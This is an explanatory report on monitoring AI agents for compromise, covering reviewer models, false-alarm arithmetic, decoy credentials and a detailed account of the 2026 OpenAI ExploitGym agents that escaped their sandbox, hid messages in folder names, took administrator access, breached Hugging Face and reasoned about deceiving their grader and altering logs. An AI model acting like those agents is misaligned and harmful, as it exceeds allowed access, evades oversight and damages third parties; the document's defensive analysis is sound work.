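A reviewing model can judge a session without a history or labelled attacks. It gets the assigned task and the calls, and perhaps a written policy. In the support example it would be asked whether summarising tickets requires a deployment account's cloud key. Its verdict can come with a reason, which an analyst can check against the trace. (Teams also use models to help analysts sort alerts, but those start work only after something else has fired.)

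Liu and colleagues also had plain language models judge the same sessions without any learned rules, which gives some idea of how well this works. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, the two best models for their system, each caught 78% of the abnormal clinic sessions on their own. In purchasing, they caught 76% and 49% respectively. Their false-positive rates, again by calculation, were between 2% and 5%.

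GPT-OSS-120B did worst on purchasing sessions whose call order looked normal but whose request had gone to the wrong place, such as a supplier audit sent to the equipment division instead of services. It caught 13 of 150 such sessions, compared with 130 when it had rules learned from past sessions. A general model can recognise that reading a stranger's password is odd, but it needs company-specific information to recognise that an audit request went to the wrong division. Giving the reviewer a summary of the agent's normal behaviour is likely to help more than instructing it to be stricter.

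The false alarm rate can also differ sharply between agents. Gemma-3-27B, judging alone, apparently flagged about half of the harmless clinic sessions and less than 1% of the harmless purchasing ones. A team that tests a reviewer on one agent should test it again before using it on another.

Written policies help when they are clear. Kahani and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, the text of the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to label transcripts. On 251 sessions with violations, its labels matched those of their automatic check 88% of the time, and it flagged 4% of harmless transcripts. Agreement was 100% for disclosing someone's data after they had asked for its deletion, but only 71% for missing consent, where people can disagree about whether consent is required. An instruction such as "only do what the task needs" leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

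An attacker may try to persuade the reviewer as well as the agent. If the reviewer reads the support ticket, it also reads any claim in it that a manager approved the export. Withholding the ticket keeps such claims from the reviewer but also hides the best evidence of planted instructions. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to judge the calls against the task first, without outside text, and then read that text separately if the calls seem wrong. Approvals should come from the application's own records. C-Trace handles consent this way, so a user's claim to have consented yesterday has no effect.

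### Review before a call runs

Coding agents often run in a sandbox that restricts which files they can change and which networks they can reach. When a call needs more access than the sandbox allows, the application can hold it and either ask a person for permission or send it to a reviewing model, along with the task and recent history. The reviewing model allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. Most calls stay inside the sandbox and run without review, so the delay falls mainly on the calls that could do the most harm. This review doesn't catch harm done inside the sandbox, such as an agent misusing a database it already has permission to query.

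OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face describes a preliminary retrospective test of this kind of review. The review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, so every run would have had at least one flag. This is encouraging for detection, but the test measured recall on runs that OpenAI already knew had gone wrong. Measuring how often the reviewer would block harmless work requires running it over ordinary sessions and counting the refusals.

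A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. It might have stopped or found a route that needed no extra permission. Codex tried to download Python even after Sophos had blocked it, which shows that even a harmless agent may keep trying.

The wording of a refusal affects how often agents retry a blocked action. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe because something changed while the agent was planning, then recorded whether the agent tried them again. Agents retried in 48.2% of cases when the refusal contained only a notice that the record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy. They retried in 1.6% when it included the failed condition and the current value. These were small models that were not under attack, so a hijacked agent might respond differently. For harmless agents, though, clear refusals should leave analysts with fewer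 repeated attempts to review.

Warnings could in principle come even earlier. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity just before it acts, whether the next tool call will be low, medium or high risk. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model normally don't have. The risk levels are also based on the type of action. Sending messages and logging in count as high risk, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has hijacked the agent.

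An approved call can become unsafe before it runs. For example, a reviewer's approval of a role for a new employee might expire while the agent is still preparing the change. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that ran just before a database write but as a separate step. When they forced another change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all decisions in the test ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% did.

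Making the database check the conditions as part of the write closed the gap for every condition the researchers had listed. It didn't help with conditions they had left out, such as whether the approval had expired, so the role change went through every time despite an expired approval.

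## Why rare attacks make most alerts false, and how evidence is combined

A detector that flags only 1% of harmless sessions can still produce more than a hundred false alerts for every real one, because harmless sessions in an organisation vastly outnumber compromised ones.

Precision depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are compromised:

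`precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))`

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both compromised and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose an organisation runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are compromised. A detector with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 0.9%. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

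The figure of 10 is an assumption, and precision is very sensitive to it. The same detector gives these results at other base rates:

| Compromised sessions per 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

The bottom row resembles a benchmark in which half the sessions are attacks. A vendor could truthfully report 99% precision on that benchmark, and the customer would still get a hundred false alerts for each real one.

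Improving recall enough to catch all 10 compromised sessions would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the alerts to be real at the current recall, false alerts would have to fall to 9 a day. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless sessions.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) first argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

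Axelsson then considers a small computer site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At that same rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would have 58% real alarms. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

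### Errors add up over a session

A rule that checks individual calls has many chances to be wrong in one session. If it wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is:

`1 − (1 − e)^n`

This formula gives the 18% chance mentioned earlier, for a session of 200 calls and an error rate of 0.1% per call. If every session in the example organisation were that long, the rule would wrongly flag about 18,000 of them a day. To wrongly flag only 0.009% of sessions, the rule could be wrong about at most one call in 2.2 million.

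Real errors often cluster, because an agent that confuses a rule once is likely to do so again. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested filters that scan tool results for planted instructions, using AgentDojo's harmless tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the results, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged nearly as many results (29.5%) but would have stopped only 59.8% of the tasks, so its errors were more concentrated. Clustering reduces the number of sessions affected, but one agent may then trigger an alert in almost every session it runs.

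### Combining signals

A team can get more from imperfect detectors by combining their evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the number of compromised sessions with the number of harmless ones. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is in compromised sessions:

`likelihood ratio = share of compromised sessions with the signal / share of harmless sessions with the signal`

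`new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio`

Before any alert, the odds that a session in the example is compromised are about 1 to 10,000. The detector has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), so an alert raises the odds to about 90 to 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.9%, as before.

Suppose the agent's credential also appears from a network it has never used, which happens in 50% of compromised sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. If this signal is independent of the detector, it multiplies the odds of compromise by 100, to 9,000:10,000, which is a probability of about 47%.

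Requiring both signals would leave only about ten alerts a day, four or five of them real, but recall would fall from 90% to 45% because half of the compromised sessions never show a new network. Reviewing the sessions with both signals first and keeping the rest in the queue is usually better. The lack of a new network only lowers a flagged session's probability of compromise from 0.9% to about 0.45%, so it doesn't rule compromise out.

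### When two alerts are really one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among harmless sessions and among compromised ones. Changes to network routes have little to do with what an agent reads, so the assumption is plausible in the example above. The assumption often fails when two rules monitor the same activity.

Suppose one rule searches the host's log for programs that open a credential file, and another searches the agent's trace for calls that read one. Each has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so one alert multiplies the odds of compromise by 90. If both rules fire on every credential read, harmless or not, the second alert adds no evidence, and the chance of compromise stays at 0.9%, where the first alert left it. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 90 twice will wrongly estimate 45%.

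The correct ratio for the trace alert uses only sessions that the host rule has already flagged. If the trace rule fires on 90% of the compromised sessions in that group and 30% of the harmless ones, its ratio is 3. The probability of compromise given both alerts is then about 2.6%.

A team that gets around a thousand false alerts a day can easily measure how often the two rules fire together on harmless sessions, but it will probably have to stage attacks to measure this on compromised ones.

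*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an experimental investigation system that cannot reach a verdict without evidence from at least two distinct sources. This is a sensible minimum, but distinct sources can still record the same event, as the host's log and the trace do here.

A reviewing model may not be independent either. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on operating-system logs from 51 scenarios and found that they often mistook harmless activity for attacks. The models' explanations suggested they were highly sensitive to unusual names and large volumes of activity. If a rule flags an agent for reading twenty credential files and a model agrees that the session looks suspicious, both may be reacting to the same burst of reads.

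### Decoy credentials

A team can also create a strong signal by planting decoy credentials, such as cloud keys with no permissions. Suppose half of compromised sessions tried to use a decoy, but only one in 100,000 harmless sessions did. The likelihood ratio would be 50,000, and the example organisation would get about five true alerts and one false alert a day, a precision of 83%.

This depends on harmless agents almost never using the decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for a related idea, decoy tools with names such as `admin_shell`, arguing that no harmless request leads to them. That seems too confident, because an uncompromised agent that can't finish a job with its normal tools might well try `admin_shell`.

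In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) saw a harmless agent make this kind of mistake. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debug page, found a planted key there and used that instead. The system then cut off its access. In another run with a different model, the agent saw the planted key but did not use it.

Agents that search broadly are especially likely to find decoys. An agent looking for one setting may read every file in a folder, and the agent in Fishbein's example that copied a whole keychain would have copied any decoy in it. Reading a decoy is therefore much weaker evidence than trying to log in with it. Even a login attempt doesn't prove an outsider is involved, because an agent debugging a failed connection may try every key it has found.

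#### What the tests found

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) placed fake tools and fake credentials in agents' environments and checked call arguments against lists of approved values. The combined system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini figure is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which none of 512 attacks on that model succeeded.

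The approved-value lists produced most of the alerts, firing 120 times on GPT-4o-mini compared with 15 times for the fake tools. The fake credentials caught some attacks aimed specifically at stealing credentials, but never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to browse the files containing them.

Rassul and Rashid also recorded no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.79%, nearly ninety times the 0.009% that the example organisation needs. The runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, so they were less varied than 485 separate tasks would be. Showing that the true rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm. A company with 100,000 sessions a day could collect that many in less than a day.

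Companies that sell decoys report high detection rates. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, describes tests by the vendor Tracebit in which ten models attacked an AWS environment in a total of 951 runs. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in compromise, a decoy triggered an alert before the attack succeeded, and the median alert came eight minutes before the first critical action. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents on the company's test networks triggered its decoy service every time.

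Neither vendor gives a false-alarm rate. Their agents were also searching an environment for targets, whereas a support agent following one planted instruction may go straight to the customer database and never encounter a decoy.

*From Lure to Alert* (O'Donnell, 2026) offers a little evidence from production. It describes a pilot that hid 50 decoy emails in Microsoft 365 mailboxes and produced three alerts in three months. One was a real incident, apparently involving a departing employee. A precision of one in three is acceptable when there is only one alert a month.

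#### Where to put decoys and how to test them

An attacker who has found a real credential doesn't need to look for another. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, an attacking agent ignored decoys elsewhere on a server because a debug page exposed a working key.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, 20 for each of three setups. When the page exposed the real key, the agent stole the records every time. It never succeeded when the page was removed or held a decoy key instead. The agent used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions, so the decoy was very good at detection, but removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The agent was told where the page was, so the test doesn't show how often an attacker would find a decoy unaided.

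These results suggest putting a decoy where a team has just removed a real secret, or next to valuable secrets that few tasks need, rather than in a folder that agents routinely search. Thinkst recommends using notes on shared drives or an internal wiki to lead attackers to its decoy service, but an internal agent could follow the same notes while searching the wiki to answer an employee's question.

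The decoy also has to look real. *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that a skilled attacker can recognise a cloud key made from a template, with a generic username and the default region, because real credentials follow an organisation's naming habits. Attacking agents can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that help. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive and that decoys will need constant retesting.

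Before relying on a decoy, the team should count how often its agents read or use it during normal work. It should then stage a session that tries to log in with the decoy and check that the alert arrives with the right session label. Both tests are worth repeating after a model update.

Removing decoys that cause false alarms can make an intruder harder to detect. In a second pilot, O'Donnell removed decoy emails containing the words "invoice" and "wire", and the intruder searched for only those two words. An untouched decoy is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

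### How likely must a compromise be before acting?

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a session is compromised, ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper when:

`p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)`

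Suppose a missed compromise costs $50,000 and checking an alert takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, which costs $15. An alert is then worth checking if the probability of compromise is above 0.03%. Even the detector with 0.9% precision meets that threshold, so low precision alone is not a reason to switch it off.

The number of analysts limits how many compromises are found. Five people working eight hours each can check 240 alerts a day. If they choose at random from the 1,009 alerts, they will find about two of the nine real compromises. If they start with alerts from sessions that also show a new network, they will find five or six.

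More disruptive responses need stronger evidence. If shutting down an agent costs $2,000 in lost work, the threshold is about 4%, so the detector's alert alone doesn't justify a shutdown, but the alert plus a new network does. If a short pause costs only $100, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Ghifiardi recommends reversible responses for this reason, and used one that blocked only the flagged client for 15 minutes. In a cloud test, the system refused the attacker's request within about 0.3 seconds of the start of a decoy login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

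The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, which is true only if the response comes in time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every signal is too expensive and ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. Waiting for more evidence is risky with agents. In the support session described earlier, the agent posted the billing records 70 seconds after it opened the credential file. A team can safely wait only if it can hold the agent's next privileged call in the meantime.

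### What false alerts do to analysts

Axelsson thought people might stop taking alarms seriously even at 50% precision. His evidence came from power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments with security analysts.

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) later surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 21 in seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion-detection systems overwhelming.

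The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Another participant said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and a third participant said 50 in 200. Alert volume also varies. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say a standard centre receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, but 45% of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed received fewer than 5,000.

Interviewees also distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detects the activity it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. They attributed most of their false positives to these. One company sold a piece of furniture with the words "drop table" in its name. Because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Many of the alerts that coding agents cause are also benign triggers.

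Analysts don't always bear the costs that an organisation would put into the threshold formula. Some who worked for outside clients told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst but gives the client more alerts.

The problem seems to persist. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey of hundreds of security professionals by the vendor Vectra. Respondents said that false positives were causing burnout and letting real threats through. Vectra sells detection tools, so it benefits from that finding, and neither study measured how many real alerts tired analysts dismiss. The effect could be large. If analysts in the example organisation wrongly dismissed half of the real alerts, they would find only 45% of the compromises, even with a detector that has 90% recall.

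The retailer Target had that kind of failure in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection system found malware stealing customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

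## How alerts were handled in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's security tools raised three main alerts about its own agents in the summer of 2026, and none was a false alarm. After the first, staff let the agents continue. After the second, they repaired the server that the agents had broken into and restarted the tests. OpenAI did not find out until after the third alert that its agents had also broken into Hugging Face.

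According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access, and left out its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, an internal server that fetched them from outside. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was trained to be highly persistent and was responsible for most of the intrusion.

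No outsider controlled the agents, so from OpenAI's side they were misdirected. From Hugging Face's side they were intruders with stolen credentials.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI considers these unsolved tasks a significant reason agents began probing their surroundings.

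### The first warnings, in May

On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared Artifactory credential, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the team responded.

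### 27 June: a port sweep

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep checks which machines or services on a network accept connections, and is often an intruder's first step after getting in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

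The agents had already gone much further than a sweep. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, they exploited another flaw in Artifactory to get administrator access, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. An alert on those accounts, from a rule like the `privilege_gain` rule described earlier, would have given the responders much stronger evidence.

The agents also downloaded a plugin that could run commands on the server and first used it on 29 June. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented that, but only if the responders had also found and removed the new accounts.

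### 5 July: an outage

The next alert came only because the agents had overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the following day, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised plugins and altered settings. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, nearly nine days after the agents first got administrator access. Agents that put less load on Artifactory might have kept that access for longer.

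OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after the incident was opened. OpenAI also blocked the vulnerable functions, removed the shared credential from new workloads and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI seems to have understood the problem as a vulnerable server, and these repairs were reasonable for that, but the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and later that day they started a new message board, this time hiding their messages in folder names.

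### 19 July: unusual identity calls

Over the next five days, the agents got into Hugging Face. They found login tokens that its users had accidentally published, then exploited flaws in its dataset-processing system to read production secrets and run commands. Elastic's rules for this intrusion look for outcomes like these. Within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator access to several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, so they could make their own administrator credentials.

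Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring tool finally raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual identity-related API calls from roles associated with Artifactory. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym but at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the worst damage inside OpenAI happened during that gap:

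- At 14:43, agents were using stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- At 15:59, they took full control of the machine underneath an Artifactory container.
- At 16:48, they created another Artifactory administrator account.

Earlier activity that had been missed made it easier for agents running on a different model to regain administrator access. They found and used signing-key material that previous agents had left on the server.

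Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI's Artifactory hostname had also appeared in that investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

| Alert | Privileged actions already taken | Explanation accepted | Delay |
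|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: port sweep | Administrator access to Artifactory and two new administrator accounts | A known cybersecurity evaluation | Eight more days before responders found the administrator access |
| 5 July: outage | The same, plus plugins that ran commands | Apparently, a vulnerable server that OpenAI could repair | Nearly nine days after the first administrator access |
| 19 July: unusual identity calls | The Hugging Face intrusion and the theft of a signing key | At first, an internal problem unrelated to Hugging Face | Eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access, and five and a half hours from alert to shutdown |

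All three dates fell on a weekend, and 12:03 UTC on 19 July was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI's report doesn't discuss staffing, and the timing may not have mattered.

### How "this is an expected test" settled a true alert

On 27 June, responders accepted the explanation that the sweep came from a cybersecurity evaluation, in which agents are supposed to carry out attacks. The explanation was correct about the source, but it didn't show that the agents were staying within the test.

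An ExploitGym agent should attack the target in its task, but it has no reason to scan the surrounding research network, exchange messages with agents in other runs or use a package server to reach other systems. The responders had found all three activities, and the test didn't explain them.

A port sweep alone is weak evidence in such an environment, because hacking tests probably produce many of them. The message board and the use of Artifactory as a route through the network were much stronger evidence. If responders judge the whole case by the port sweep, they can mistake a true alert for what Alahmadi and colleagues call a benign trigger.

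Stopping is also the better choice under the cost formula from the previous section. If halting a run wastes $5,000 of computing time and a missed breakout costs $1 million, stopping is cheaper when the chance of a breakout is above about 0.5%. These amounts are invented, but even if a breakout cost only $100,000, a pause would be worthwhile unless the staff were at least 95% sure that the agents were contained.

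The on-call staff may have had better reasons than these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. So the claim that the staff let the run continue because of the known test is probably right, but it is an inference.

### A shared credential and scattered knowledge

The credential that many research workloads shared gave agents on unrelated tasks a common place to leave messages, and it was the starting point for their first administrator access. It probably also made Artifactory's log less useful for tracing activity to a particular agent. Responders still traced the sweep to ExploitGym, so they must have had other evidence.

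Removing the credential in July solved the attribution problem only briefly. By 9 July, agents had found a way to get from the rebuilt server anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

Different staff also knew about different parts of the agents' behaviour. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in May. The on-call staff learned about the board on 27 June, and responders found the administrator access on 5 July. But OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

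Someone with all of this information would have had good reason to expect the agents to try again, because they had repeatedly looked for internet access and shared what they learned. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the message board and internet access were available, so wiping the server could not remove whatever the model had learned from using them.

Security teams reviewing one session at a time would have missed much of this activity. Outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One agent could find a credential and another could use it. The second agent's trace might show it reading a note and logging in, but not where the credential came from. Security teams can detect this kind of coordination by searching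 for the same credential, file or outside account in several sessions that should be unrelated.

### OpenAI's concession and its critics

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a similar sentence with "should have" instead of "could have", which would be a stronger admission.

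Jake Williams, an expert consulted by the security research firm IANS, calls the failure "nothing short of negligence". He argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory but didn't add monitoring that would catch further attempts. This criticism is most convincing for the days after 5 July, because OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise by then, and the new restrictions on the server still didn't produce an alert when agents reached the internet again. Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS expert, criticizes the report's advice that other defenders learn from the incident, because the report doesn't describe what they should do.

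Outside researchers checked only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and Cotra, from the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, so it excludes the warnings in May and the response on 19 July. CrowdStrike also helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

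Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt would help show how clearly OpenAI had told them what was off limits. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces after such incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### How Hugging Face noticed

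Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion within a day of the agents reaching its production systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last attacker action Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July, which suggests it detected the intrusion around 11 July, when the agents first read secrets from a production worker.

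According to Hugging Face, the correlated signals that exposed the intrusion came from a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate likely threats from routine noise in security logs. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said the security team first saw many simultaneous attack attempts, some of them clumsy. The way they ran in parallel suggested that this was not an ordinary human attacker.

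Detection rules should cover attempts as well as completed changes. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent made every destructive cloud call with an option that only simulates the action. A rule triggered only by completed deletions would have missed all of those calls.

Hugging Face did better than OpenAI, but it had no planned hacking test that could explain the activity, so its staff had less reason to dismiss an alert. The agents also kept collecting credentials and copying source code after they were detected, until 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts reached responders more slowly that weekend.

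#### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 9 to 13 July. The agents had used a sandbox at another company as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while fighting the intrusion. It matched those logs with records from its own dataset workers and API.

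Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The model helped decode most of the encrypted material, and Hugging Face says the analysis took hours when it would usually take days. The company recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need one.

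Other victims may not be able to repeat this, because few will obtain an attacker's own logs. The count of 17,600 actions also includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response plan addresses both weaknesses that let the June alert pass, too little evidence and too much freedom to continue. To collect more evidence, OpenAI is introducing the same basic monitoring across all its research environments, covering identity and permission changes, network traffic, and the control plane (the part of a cloud system that creates and configures resources). It is also adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires that work like the decoys described earlier, and automated tests of whether its controls still work.

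OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitors read this text alongside the agent's tool calls. They would have been useful in this intrusion because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI found that agents had reasoned explicitly about deceiving the benchmark's automated grader and had tried to alter records of their actions. It says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its monitors read.

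The new response rules are stricter about time:

- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity.
- The most severe alerts page responders at any hour.
- If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, staff who receive a severe alert now need enough evidence to let the run continue, whereas on 27 June staff had asked whether there was enough reason to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report leaves it to the teams. Tools to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page were still in development in August.

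The rule would probably have helped on 19 July. If responders had received that alert within 30 minutes and paused the runs 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they actually read the 956 secrets, according to OpenAI's timeline. It's less clear whether the rule would have applied on 27 June, because a port sweep might not count as severe. OpenAI is writing separate criteria for that, including unauthorised coordination between runs, which the responders had seen.

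### Results since August

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the expanded monitoring system. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then examines what they flag and a random 5% of the rest, in case the classifiers miss new kinds of misbehaviour. An investigating agent can read the full history of a suspicious case. For sensitive workloads, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

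When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The 30 hours fits an escape that OpenAI dates to the night of 9 July, but by its own timeline, agents reached a public website almost two days earlier, and others had reached the internet in May. The delay from the first sign of trouble could therefore be much longer than 30 minutes. The monitoring wasn't running on these evaluations in July, and the replay suggests it would have made a difference.

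A real incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training exploited a faulty domain-name setting to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

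The response was much faster than in July, although one incident can't show how often the monitors miss something. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

### When thieves use the agent's tokens: Drift

Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't help if an intruder uses the agent's credentials directly. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, a website chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers had given Drift access tokens for other services, including their Salesforce customer databases.

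Google's threat intelligence group reported that intruders used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from many Salesforce databases. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The useful evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which recorded the Drift application's logins and the queries run under its account. The intruders deleted their query jobs, but the log entries remained.

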